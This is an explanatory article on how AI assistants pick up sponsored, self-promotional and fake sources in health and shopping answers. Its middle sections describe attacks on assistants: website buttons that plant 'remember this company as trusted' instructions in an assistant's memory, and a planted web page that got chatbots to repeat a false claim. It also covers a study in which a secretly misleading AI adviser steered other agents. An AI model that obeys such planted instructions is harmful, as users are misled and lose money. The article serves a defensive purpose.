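| Google AI Overviews | 21,028 | 23.6% | 77% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 52,575 | 22.5% | 91% | 5% |

ChatGPT's 91% makes it look more reliant on commercial pages than it is. It had the lowest share of commercial citations but averaged 19 matched sources per answer, about twice as many as the others. If 22.5% of its citations were commercial and spread evenly, about 99% of its answers would contain at least one. The 91% also excludes the 16.9% of ChatGPT answers for which GetCited could match no source. Including them lowers the figure to about 76%. The 5% in the last column is a better guide to how often ChatGPT depends mainly on commercial pages, although a single affiliate list can still determine which brand it names.

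The scanner both overcounted and undercounted commercial ties. Some false positives remain, such as the phrase "employer-sponsored plans", which it flagged as an advertising label. Rijo reports GetCited's estimate that correcting them could lower the total by a few points. Counting each page once, instead of each time an assistant cited it, gives 20.5%. But the scanner could not find undisclosed ties, and GetCited could not measure how many it missed. The scanner's markers were also not designed to detect a company recommending its own product on its own blog. The true share of citations with some commercial interest behind them is therefore probably above 25.4%, even though GetCited benefits from a high number.

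A study by Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams, seems to contradict this. It found that 99% of cited links come from non-paid sources, according to MediaPost's *The AI Media Arena*. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. Marketers often call coverage "earned" if the brand didn't buy the space, and XFunnel, a firm that tracks brands in AI answers, puts affiliate sites in that category. A list of collagen products can be "non-paid" in this sense and still earn a commission on each sale.

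GetCited's figures may already be out of date for ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that government health, research and regulatory sites had climbed ChatGPT's US citation rankings. It covers citations in general, so it doesn't show whether answers to questions like "which one should I buy?" have also changed.

### How a paid post becomes neutral advice

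An assistant launders paid content when it passes on an advertisement as neutral advice. This usually takes several steps, and nobody has to lie at any of them. The table shows the steps for a fictional collagen brand.

| Step | What happens | What a reader can still learn about the money |
|---|---|---|
| Paid post | The brand pays an influencer, who labels the video as an ad and praises the powder | That the brand paid the influencer |
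| Listicle, an article in the form of a list | An affiliate site includes the powder among its ten best as "a favourite of fitness creators" | That the site earns commission, but no longer that the brand paid the influencer |
| Summary | Software removes the site's affiliate notice, and the assistant condenses the list | Nothing, from the text the assistant has |
| Answer | The assistant tells a user that the powder is a popular choice for skin | Nothing, unless the user opens a cited link and finds the notice |

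Mention of the two payments in this chain is lost at different steps. The summary omits the site's commission, which better extraction would preserve. The person who wrote the listicle had already left out the influencer's fee, perhaps without knowing about it, so only following the claim back to the video would reveal it.

A link under the answer helps less than it seems to, because it leads to the listicle rather than the paid video, and many pages that an assistant reads get no link at all. Built In's *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* describes an analysis in which only 15% of the 548,534 pages that ChatGPT retrieved for 15,000 prompts made it into the final response. Users can't check whether any of the other pages influenced the wording. When the assistant doesn't search, as Southern reports was the case for most of ChatGPT's free, logged-out answers, there may be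 no page to link to.

Dejan's video transcript *How Search Grounding Biased an LLM Against YouTube* describes how a user asked Anthropic's assistant Claude to recommend a platform for webinars. Claude searched, found vendors' blogs and affiliate lists, and recommended several paid tools. It dismissed YouTube, incorrectly claiming that YouTube couldn't share a screen without extra software. Claude corrected the mistake after the user told it to search only official product documentation.

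This is a single anecdote, and the remedy worked because the user asked what a product can do, which its maker knows. Official documentation would not settle whether a collagen powder improves skin.

### Pages written for assistants

The listicle in the example was written for people, but some content is written and placed so that AI systems will cite or recommend it. This is called generative engine optimisation. Much of it is harmless. For example, a supplement company that publishes a clear table of ingredients and doses makes an assistant's answer better.

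Companies also write "best of" lists and put themselves at the top. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* examined answers to 18,084 questions about software on Google and several AI platforms. Depending on the platform, 34% to 47% of the listicles cited were self-promotional. Of these, 87% ranked the company's own product first and only 16% clearly disclosed who was behind the list. The self-promotional share varied from 12% to 76% between types of software, so it would be unwise to assume any particular figure for skincare. An assistant can easily check for this kind of list by comparing the website's name with the winner's.

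AI has made such pages easy to produce, so a company can fill dozens of sites with lists that look independent of one another. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection tool classified about 16% of the sources the assistants cited as AI-generated. Those pages aren't necessarily paid for or wrong, since a clinic may well use AI to draft a leaflet.

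Forum posts are harder to trace. A seller can pay someone to ask which magnesium helps with sleep and pay someone else to reply with a brand. The thread then looks like ordinary users sharing their experience, which is what makes forums worth reading. US and EU law both prohibit such posts, but readers can rarely identify them from the text alone. The accounts' histories might reveal them, for example if the person who replied has recommended the same brand in twenty other threads, but an assistant that retrieves only one thread can't see those histories.

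Some claims that AI assistants repeat are made up. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then repeated his false claim to excel at it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the work took about 20 minutes and that the page had little competition because hardly anyone searches for the topic. Germain also discussed the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

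If a supplement company invents a name for its blend of herbs, the only pages about that blend will be its own and those of people it has paid. An assistant can avoid relying only on those pages by looking up the individual herbs.

Tests with invented companies have had mixed results. ConsumerAffairs reports that the marketing agency Fractl placed a made-up company next to five real competitors in simulated search results, and six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, used 56 questions about an invented brand in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. Two older ChatGPT models handled 53 or 54 of them correctly, while Perplexity failed about 40%. Many of the Ahrefs questions were about events that never happened, whereas Fractl's models were given search results that listed the company as real.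 A model that rejects questions with false premises may well still trust a false search result. Fractl also put the company in the search results itself, and getting into them is the hard part for a real seller.

A different technique targets the assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found websites with buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one also sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 companies, some of them in health. All 31 were real businesses rather than scammers. The instructions worked better on some assistants than on others, and Microsoft reports that several behaviours it had seen earlier no longer occur in its own assistant, Copilot.

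This bias is stored in the user's own settings, so tracing the pages behind an answer would not reveal it. A developer can prevent much of it by never letting text from a website or a link determine which sources the assistant trusts, and by asking users before storing a preference for a source.

### Shops that are not what they seem

Checking who owns a site matters most when the user is about to pay. The company Podqi tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity send shoppers to risky shops, including sites that impersonate retailers or sell knockoffs. It asked questions such as where to buy each of roughly 151 brands and which regional websites the brand has. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the total as 6,795 answers.

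Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4% (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the user. The problem was worst for smaller brands, probably because fewer genuine pages compete with the fake ones. Many supplement and skincare brands are small, and a counterfeit cream or capsule can do more harm than a counterfeit shoe.

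Assistants can also be misled about brands that have closed or changed hands. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner, Next, no longer runs a separate website for it. Futurism reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT recommending fake Russell & Bromley shops to someone asking for the brand's popular bags. Checking who owns the brand now would have shown that any "official" shop was suspect. For products still on sale, an assistant can start from the manufacturer's own list of retailers. The manufacturer also has an interest in that list, but here it matches the buyer's.

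### When no tie turns up

Often all five checks will find nothing, which is only weak evidence that a post is independent. Suppose that companies paid for 300 of 600 posts about a supplement, and that creators disclosed the payment in 100 of those 300. That leaves 500 posts without a disclosure, and companies paid for 200 of them. If an assistant picks one of these 500 posts at random, the chance that a company paid for it is 40%, down from 50% before the assistant looked for a disclosure.

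The numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones, even for the TikTok videos that Dupuis and colleagues examined. The law also doesn't require endorsers to disclose ties that their audience already expects.

An assistant should record "no tie found" separately from "independent". It should call a source independent only if it has positive evidence, such as a publisher's policy of buying every product at full price and taking no commission, or a laboratory report that names who funded the test. "Not sponsored" in a caption is weaker evidence, because some people write it even when they received the product for free, which the FTC would count as a material connection.

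Most posts will stay in the "no tie found" group. An assistant can still use them, but it shouldn't describe them as independent reviews. When the choice of brand matters, the assistant should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty, such as a test certificate it can look up on the laboratory's website.

The opposite mistake is to accuse creators, without evidence, of taking money. Many unpaid fans write like advertisers because they grew up reading the same captions, and telling a user that a named creator was paid could seriously harm the creator. The assistant can mention a discount code or shared owner if it found one, but if it only suspects payment, it should look for a better source.

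## Discounting a claim for the speaker's interest

Suppose an assistant learns that a collagen brand paid for a dermatologist's video recommending its powder. The assistant should neither discard the video nor pass on the recommendation as if nobody had paid for it. The dermatologist may sincerely believe in the powder, but someone paid by the brand would probably praise it whether or not it worked, so the praise is weak evidence that it does.

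### What a paid recommendation is worth

The value of a recommendation as evidence depends on how likely the speaker is to make it if the product works and how likely if it doesn't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A recommendation with a ratio of 1 has no value as evidence, because the speaker was equally likely to make it either way.

In this invented example, 300 of 1,000 supplements work. An unpaid reviewer recommends 90% of those that work and 20% of those that don't, which makes 270 good recommendations and 140 bad ones. A paid reviewer recommends 95% of those that work and 85% of those that don't, which makes 285 good recommendations and 595 bad ones.

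| Reviewer | Recommends it if it works | Recommends it if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a recommended supplement works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 66% |
| Paid | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 32% |

Before any recommendation, the chance that the product was good was 30%. The paid recommendation raises that chance slightly, so an assistant is also wrong to call a product bad because an influencer was paid to recommend it. It would take 14 paid reviewers, each judging independently, to provide as much evidence as one unpaid reviewer, and reviewers in the same campaign don't judge independently.

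Payment weakens a recommendation to the extent that it makes people praise things that don't work, which is what the 85% measures. Other causes can have the same effect. People who buy their own collagen, for example, may be unable to tell whether it changed their skin. If they would recommend it 60% of the time when it works and 50% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and their recommendation raises the chance that it works only to 34%. An honest fan's recommendation may therefore be hardly better evidence about wrinkles than an advertisement.

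The assistant often won't know whether anyone paid for a post. In the earlier invented example, 40% of the posts without a disclosure were paid. Mixing paid and unpaid reviewers in that proportion gives a ratio of 2.0 and a chance of 46%.

The discount for a speaker's interest applies only to claims that rest on the speaker's word and help the seller. If a dermatologist paid to promote a powder mentions that it tastes of fish, the fee gives no reason to doubt the remark, because it doesn't help sell the powder. If they cite a trial, the assistant can read it instead of relying on their word.

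### A model of the speaker's motives

Psychologists use the word vigilance for adjusting belief in a statement to the speaker's competence and motives. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, worked out how a perfectly rational listener would handle the motives. Their model, in slightly simplified notation, starts with what the speaker wants:

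J(a) = λ × L(a) + (1 − λ) × S(a)

Here, a is an action the listener might take, such as buying the powder. L(a) is what the listener gains from it, and S(a) is what the speaker gains. λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone who cares only about themselves to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener. J(a) is the combined value to the speaker.

The speaker then chooses what to say:

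P(u) ∝ exp[ β × Σ J(a) × π(a | u) ]

P(u) is the probability that the speaker makes the remark u, such as "buy this powder". π(a | u) is the probability that a listener who takes every remark at face value would take action a after hearing u, and Σ sums over the listener's possible actions. β (beta) measures how reliably the speaker picks the remark that serves their aims. When β is 0, they choose remarks at random. The exponential function, exp, makes any value positive, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the probabilities until they add up to 1.

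A vigilant listener reasons backwards from the remark:

P(L | u) ∝ P(u | L, S, λ) × P(L) × P(S) × P(λ)

P(L), P(S) and P(λ) are the listener's prior beliefs about their own gain, the speaker's gain and the speaker's benevolence. P(u | L, S, λ) is the probability from the previous formula. A listener who is unsure of the speaker's gain or benevolence sums the results over all possible values of each. P(L | u) is what the listener should believe about their own gain after hearing the remark.

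Suppose a follower gains 1 from buying a powder that works and loses 1 from buying one that doesn't, β is 2, and the chance that the powder works is again 30%. A creator who earns commission can say "buy it" or "don't". The table gives the chance that the powder works after the creator says "buy it".

| Creator's benevolence (λ) | No commission | Commission equal to the follower's gain | Commission three times the follower's gain |
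|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 43% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 69% | 63% |

A large commission is enough to explain why a creator recommends a powder, so the recommendation is weaker evidence that the powder is good. The commission matters much less if the creator cares a great deal about the follower. If the creator doesn't care about the follower at all, the recommendation is uninformative even without a commission. The assistant therefore needs a rough idea of how much the creator stands to gain, since the founder of a brand has more to gain than someone who once got a free tub.

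Oktar and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of 626 American adults, who read about someone recommending a credit card, a house or a drug. The adviser ranged from a stranger to a partner or mother, and the adviser's reward ranged from nothing to a large sum. The model's predictions correlated with the average judgements at 0.94 to 0.99 in the three scenarios, and with individuals' judgements at 0.60 on average. But subtracting the adviser's reward from their benevolence predicted the judgements about as well, so this experiment can't show that people reason the way the model describes.

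### How language models handle advertisements

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on AI models. The research team included the three psychologists who developed the formula.

In the simplest experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. They then saw a number from another player, who had been shown an easier version of the picture. The number was either the player's real answer, which the model had "spied", or advice that might be dishonest. Both models shifted their estimates less towards advice than towards spied answers, as people do, and they shifted further when the players shared their winnings. Step-by-step reasoning made the models rely more on the other player's number. They moved over 60% of the way to it in three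 of four conditions, compared with 34% to 37% for people.

The next experiment used the credit card, house and drug scenarios with ten models. In the drug scenario, a doctor prescribes a drug after taking between $0 and $10,000 from its maker. The models rated separately how much the doctor cared about the patient, how welcome the money was, and how good the drug was likely to be. Wu and colleagues put the ratings of care and money into the formula and measured how closely its predictions correlated with the drug ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

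Four leading models without a built-in reasoning stage scored between 0.79 and 0.91. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 0.79 when it played the person receiving the advice but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it, which is an assistant's position.

The last experiment used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube, for products ranging from internet privacy software to nutrition powder. GPT-4o replaced the brand names with general descriptions so that the models couldn't rely on prior information about the brands. Three models then rated each product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers. Wu and colleagues asked in four ways, and repeated the test with an extra sentence telling the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, especially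 its intentions and incentives.

| Model | Short scenarios (average) | YouTube segments | YouTube segments with the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The extra sentence made a statistically significant difference in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question. Transcript length also mattered. In one version with the extra sentence, GPT-4o scored 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero on the longest quarter. Real transcripts are full of jokes, product features and personal stories, which probably make the models give less weight to the payment.

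The score measures whether a model's ratings are consistent with one another, not whether the model believed the advertisements, and nobody checked whether the products were any good. A model that gave all 300 products the same middling rating would show no correlation, even though no advertisement had influenced it. The payment in the scenarios also ranged from nothing to a large sum, while every YouTube channel had a sponsor and the models had to guess what the deal was worth. With less variation to detect, even a very careful reader would have scored lower on the YouTube material. The experiment does show that a model can account for a speaker's motives well in a tidy test but inconsistently in the material an assistant actually reads.

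### Tests on newer models

All the models in those experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the YouTube test on 2026 models. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested six of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The models worked as agents on three kinds of task. In the shopping task, they had to find the best of four real online listings, one of which was a scam. The other two were finding a safe download among websites with malware and choosing a code change that fixed a security flaw. Another AI model, secretly instructed either to help or to mislead, sent them suggestions. On their own, the agents solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Misleading advice cut their success rate by 41 percentage points overall and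 by 46 points in the shopping task.

When asked, the agents could tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated misleading suggestions at −0.47 on average and helpful ones at 0.54. But they often didn't use this ability before acting. Warning them that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points, though it also made them use good advice less.

Robinson and colleagues got better results by splitting the work among three calls to the model. One extracts the action the adviser recommends, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The system follows the adviser only if its running estimate of the adviser's usefulness is higher than the model's own success rate. This recovered 36 points when the advice was misleading but lost 17 points when it was good.

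The test sets were small, with four to ten tasks of each kind. The adviser also knew the right answer and set out to deceive, while most influencers do neither. Still, an assistant could divide the work the same way when judging a sponsored video. It could note which powder the video recommends, look up the evidence in a separate call that doesn't include the video, and only then compare the two.

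### Who pays for the trials

Companies also pay for research, so looking up the evidence doesn't avoid the problem. A placebo group makes it harder to make a useless product look effective, but the sponsor can still influence what the researchers measure and whether they publish. If a powder does nothing, a trial with one outcome fixed in advance has a 5% chance of finding a "significant" benefit under the usual standard. If the researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes and report whichever improved, that chance rises to 40%, just as paying a reviewer makes praise for a useless product more likely.

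Collagen supplements are a good example. In 2025 the Korean researchers Seung-Kwon Myung and Yunseo Park pooled 23 randomised trials with 1,474 participants, as reported in NutraIngredients' *Industry pushes back on meta-analysis concluding collagen supplements show no benefit* (2025). Together, the trials showed better hydration and elasticity and fewer wrinkles. When Myung and Park split the trials by funding, the benefits appeared only in the group funded by pharmaceutical or supplement companies. The higher-quality trials also showed no significant effect on any of the three outcomes.

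Industry representatives disputed the review. One group, GROW, which called itself independent, described collagen peptides as "among the most well-studied ingredients for skin health" (CosmeticsDesign, 2025). An assistant shouldn't dismiss an objection because of who makes it, but how many studies exist is a separate question from who paid for them.

The small number of independent trials is a better reason for caution. Grimes and Mahto counted the results by sponsor in two earlier meta-analyses, from 2021 and 2023, which share many trials.

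| Meta-analysis and outcome | Industry trials that found a significant benefit | Independent trials that found one |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, hydration | 4 of 7 | 0 of 2 |
| 2021, elasticity | 4 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| 2023, hydration | 6 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| 2023, elasticity | 5 of 12 | 1 of 5 |

Even with the same 4-in-7 chance of success as the industry trials, the two independent hydration trials in the top row would both fail 18% of the time. No single row is convincing, but all four show a difference in the same direction. Grimes and Mahto count one independent trial that showed a benefit, yet they conclude that independent trials show none.

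Their re-analysis has another weakness. After correcting errors in the earlier work, they tested whether larger doses had larger effects and found no relationship. They could have found this either because collagen does nothing or because one gram works as well as ten.

Later reviews disagree about collagen. Batool, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Oral Collagen Peptides and Skin Rejuvenation*, pooled 35 trials with 2,534 participants and found moderate improvements in hydration and elasticity but no effect on wrinkles. The average effect on elasticity was zero until they removed two trials with extreme negative results. They also say that independent trials had effects similar to those of sponsored ones, but they cite only two independent trials, one of which they had dropped from their hydration analysis as an extreme outlier. Their statistical checks suggested that trials with disappointing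 results were missing from the literature, though they doubt that this changes the conclusions.

Two other reviews are more favourable, but neither settles the funding question. Gotkine (2026), in *Collagen Supplements Beneficial for Dermal, Bone, Musculoskeletal Health*, reports on a review of 16 earlier reviews, which is subject to any bias in the underlying trials. *Effectiveness of dietary supplements for skin photoaging in healthy adults* (2025) pooled eight trials and found better elasticity. In its European trials, the average difference between collagen and placebo was 4.38 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a food supplement. Confusing the standard error with the standard deviation can produce figures like that, and Grimes and Mahto found this mistake in both of the meta-analyses they checked.

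An assistant can reasonably tell the user that collagen may slightly improve hydration, that companies paid for most of the trials, and that there is no good evidence that it reduces wrinkles. Ignoring every sponsored trial would be too strict, because few people without a product to sell want to pay for collagen research. Only two of the nine hydration trials in the 2021 analysis would remain.

### When the creator liked the product first

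Many creators say they only accept deals for products they already use. If that is true, the fee may not change what they say. A creator who turns down every product they don't rate highly is as informative as an unpaid reviewer. An assistant that applied the full discount to such a creator's claim would put the chance at 32% when it should be 66%.

This is a good objection when the creator can judge the product from experience. A runner who has worn out four pairs of the same shoe knows whether it causes blisters, and a later sponsorship doesn't change that. The objection is much weaker for a claim that collagen reduces wrinkles, because liking the powder was never good evidence that it worked.

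The assistant also needs some sign that the creator was enthusiastic about the product before being paid to promote it. Praise that predates the deal is good evidence, and so is a record of criticising sponsors' products. Saying "I've used this for years" in the advertisement is weak evidence, since the brand would pay the creator to say that.

A speaker's reward can be a reason for more trust if the speaker does well only when the listener does. Oktar and colleagues tested this with another 555 people. This time the speaker and listener split the referral bonus for the credit card, and the drug company paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Larger rewards now made people trust the advice more. The model predicted this, whereas subtracting the reward from the speaker's benevolence wrongly predicted less trust.

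A creator can profit from a discount code even when the follower loses money. The creator earns a commission on the sale, but a follower who saves 10% on a powder that doesn't work still wastes the other 90% of the price. Their interests would match better if the creator lost the commission whenever a disappointed customer returned the product. A coach's interests would likewise be closer to the client's if the coach charged only when the client reached their goal.

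### The penalty for honest disclosure

Discounting paid recommendations can reward creators for hiding payments, even when the assistant calculates correctly. Suppose two creators accept the same fee to praise the same supplement. One discloses it, and the assistant puts the chance that the supplement works at 32%. The other hides it, and the assistant, knowing only that 40% of such posts are paid, puts the chance at 46%. The creator who broke the rules therefore has more influence on the answer. If the assistant treats every post without a disclosure as unpaid, its estimate rises to 66%, which rewards hiding the fee even more.

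Unpaid reviewers' recommendations also count for 46% instead of 66%, because the assistant can't tell these reviewers apart from creators who hide payments. If 80% of undisclosed posts were paid, these recommendations would count for only 36%.

The assistant could avoid penalising disclosure by ignoring it, but then it would knowingly give advertisements too much weight. Punishing the hidden deals it discovers is fairer, but doing so one post at a time isn't enough. Suppose the assistant gives no weight to a recommendation when it discovers a hidden payment, which leaves the chance at 30%. With the figures above, influencers would still benefit on average from hiding payments unless the assistant caught about 85% of them.

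An assistant should therefore also give less weight to a creator's other recommendations once it is proven that the creator hid a payment. The model supports this, because concealing a payment from followers is evidence of low benevolence.

An assistant should give creators only a little extra credit for disclosing a financial interest, because the law already requires disclosure in many cases and sellers would soon learn to use it to gain trust. Criticism of a sponsor's product is better evidence of good intentions because it puts the creator's income at risk.

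### Setting the discount

The assistant should decide how much to discount each claim by asking how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. An "ad" label is one clue. Heavy use of discount codes in the field is another, and it is a reason to trust unlabeled posts less too. If a post has a discount code with the creator's name in it but no disclosure, the assistant should give it no more weight than a post that openly declares the same deal.

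In the dermatologist's video, the assistant should therefore give nearly full weight to a warning about who should avoid collagen, because the warning could reduce the sponsor's sales. It should give almost no weight to the claim that the sponsor's powder beats its rivals, and look for a comparison the brand didn't pay for. It doesn't need to rely on the dermatologist for the general claim that collagen improves skin, because it can go to the trials and check who funded them.

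## Judging expertise

After accounting for whether a speaker is paid, an assistant still has to judge whether they know the subject, because an unpaid dermatologist can be wrong about collagen and a paid fitness influencer can be right about how to squat. Qualifications help only with questions that the training covered. Presenting a claim the way a scientist would is little evidence of expertise, because anyone can learn to do it.

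### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a lay person can choose between two people who claim expertise but contradict each other. He defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a field than most people and can use them to answer new questions. A profile or follower count can show only that someone has a reputation for expertise, not that they meet this definition. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a lay person might use: the speakers' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and the agreement of other experts.

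Arguments are a limited guide to expertise because they contain many statements that only an expert can check, which Goldman calls esoteric. Someone watching a skincare video can check that a tub lists 10 grams of collagen per serving, but not whether any of it reaches the skin. They can still see whether each side answers the other's objections. Goldman argues that if one side answers every objection and the other never does, the first side probably knows more. For example, the industry group GROW's defence of collagen left the objection about company funding unanswered. Goldman warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly someone replies, since a practised speaker, such as an influencer, can sound well informed without being so.

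For agreement, Goldman gives an exact condition. If expert X makes a claim and expert Y agrees, Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X is right) > P(Y agrees | X is wrong)

A disciple who believes whatever a guru believes will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the disciple's agreement adds no evidence, even if the guru is very reliable. An assistant can gather twenty opinions in seconds, but it often can't tell whether the twenty people reached them independently.

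Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A medical board grants a licence when it believes the candidate has learned what the board considers fundamental, so the licence is as reliable as the board's own knowledge. An assistant can search public registers of doctors in several countries more easily than most users can, but it can't always tell whether a video account belongs to the doctor with that name.

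On interests, he cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the experts a lay person would turn to for a second opinion have it too.

An expert's track record may be the best evidence of expertise. A lay person may be unable to judge an answer when it is given, but Goldman points out that some answers become easier to check with time. In 2000, an ordinary person couldn't check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. An assistant could compare ten years of a creator's transcripts with later trials and product recalls, which no viewer has time to do. But creators can delete their mistakes, and most skincare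 advice is never tested so clearly.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) criticises this whole approach. It describes two ways to decide between experts, by assessing the issue or by assessing the speakers. The first is extremely unpromising for a lay person, who lacks the experts' training, but the paper also doubts that the second reliably leads to a better justified view. Unlike Goldman's lay person, an assistant can often read the trial and follow the statistics. It should therefore assess both the issue and the speakers, and rely less on the speakers wherever it can check the claim.

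### Credential, scope and independence

People often use the word "expert" for three separate things. A credential is proof of training, scope is whether someone's training or experience covers the question, and independence means having no stake in the answer.

| Speaker | Question | Credential | Scope | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon with nothing to sell | How much protein should I eat? | Yes | No, unless they have also studied nutrition | Yes |
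| Chemist employed by a skincare brand | Will the vitamin C in this serum break down in a clear bottle? | Yes, though not a medical one | Yes | No |
| Dermatologist under contract to a sunscreen brand | Is this sunscreen better than its rivals? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unpaid coach without a degree | How do I keep my heels down in a squat? | No | Yes, from experience | Yes |

An assistant that checked only for a medical degree would choose the surgeon and the dermatologist, who are the table's two worst guides to the questions listed beside their names. The chemist knows more than most doctors about how ingredients react to light and air, and the employer's interest matters little if the chemist warns against the brand's own bottle. But the chemist has no special knowledge of whether the serum treats rosacea, a skin disease.

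Researchers often criticize health influencers for speaking outside their expertise. Gell, Dave and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription Drug Promotion by Social Media Influencers*, reviewed 12 articles and found that influencers often go beyond their clinical expertise, exaggerate benefits and leave out other treatments. In one of the studies, influencers gave inaccurate information about contraception while expressing great confidence in their knowledge. In another, most of what Japanese doctors posted about COVID-19 drugs was accurate. Those doctors were writing about medicine, so the result doesn't show how accurate they would be on a topic like protein powder.

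### Doctors who promote products

A credential doesn't make its holder independent. *Patterns of Promotional Content by Dermatology Influencers on TikTok* (Ranpariya, Fathy and colleagues, 2022) examined 162 influential accounts behind popular dermatology videos in February 2021. Only 14 belonged to dermatologists, five of whom were still in training. Eight of the 14 had promotional content, and another four promoted their own products or services. Among 28 skincare accounts without credentials, 22 had promotional content and the other six promoted something of their own.

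Most accounts in both groups showed signs of promotion. The difference between 8 of 14 dermatologists and 22 of 28 accounts in the other group could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that promotion is less common among dermatologists. Ranpariya and colleagues counted only visible signs of promotion, such as disclosures and discount codes, in each account's profile and nine latest posts, so they would have missed hidden deals.

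A letter by Nguyen, Khan and Gracey (2024), *Transparency and sponsored content in social media*, cites an earlier study of dermatologists on Instagram. Among those who posted content, 45% of doctors in training and 30% of fully trained dermatologists took part in sponsored posts, some unrelated to skin. Nguyen and colleagues ask dermatologists who recommend products to state their credentials, whether the company is paying them, and whether sound studies support the product. If a dermatologist omits any of this information, an assistant can look for it.

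Less is known about how often drug companies pay the doctors who post about their drugs. Gell and colleagues raise the concern but cite a feature article for it and give no rate. In the United States, an assistant can search Open Payments, a government database of payments that drug and device makers report making to doctors. A company that sells only cosmetics or supplements doesn't have to report there, so the lack of an entry for a skincare influencer is very weak evidence that no company pays them.

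### Principles and rules for credible sources

YouTube wanted a way to pick out credible health channels, and in 2021 it sponsored an expert group to write the National Academy of Medicine's *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*. The Academy is an American scientific body, though the paper gives the group's own views. It proposes that a credible source should:

- offer information that fits the best scientific evidence available at the time
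- take steps to limit conflicts of interest and other bias
- disclose its conflicts, its errors and the limits of what it knows

The group turned each principle into attributes that a platform can look for, such as citations. It decided against a points system because some attributes matter more than others, and asked only that a source have most of them. Because checking every source was impractical, the group suggested starting with categories of sources. Platforms could presume that accredited hospitals and universities, established medical journals and government bodies are credible, and then vet them further.

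The paper acknowledges that this shortcut has weaknesses. Accreditors assess a hospital's patient care but not its Instagram account. Journals publish some studies that turn out to be wrong. The group presumed that government bodies were credible because Congress, the courts and the public can hold them to account, but it added that political leaders can distort what agencies publish. The CDC's 2025 change to its vaccine page is the kind of case it meant. Britain's Academy of Medical Royal Colleges also called accreditation and prior vetting imperfect in a 2022 paper, quoted in HIFA's *Three publications on the credibility of health information on social media*.

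For skincare and fitness, the first paper's larger gap was that it left out individuals and companies, which together produce most of the advice. A second group addressed both in 2023, in the National Academy of Medicine's *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media: Phase 2*. Individuals were the hardest to assess because no single credential exists across countries, some credible people have none, and the group accepted that having one doesn't guarantee credibility. The group asked individuals to date their posts, consult good evidence and disclose paid partnerships, and asked companies not to promote their own products in posts that give health information. It also added a principle of inclusiveness so that the standards wouldn't exclude patients and small community groups.

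These principles are a reasonable first filter for choosing which pages to read. As both groups say, they are for assessing a source, not for checking its claims. For example, a credible hospital can publish an outdated page, and a channel that meets none of the criteria can still correctly report how a cream smells.

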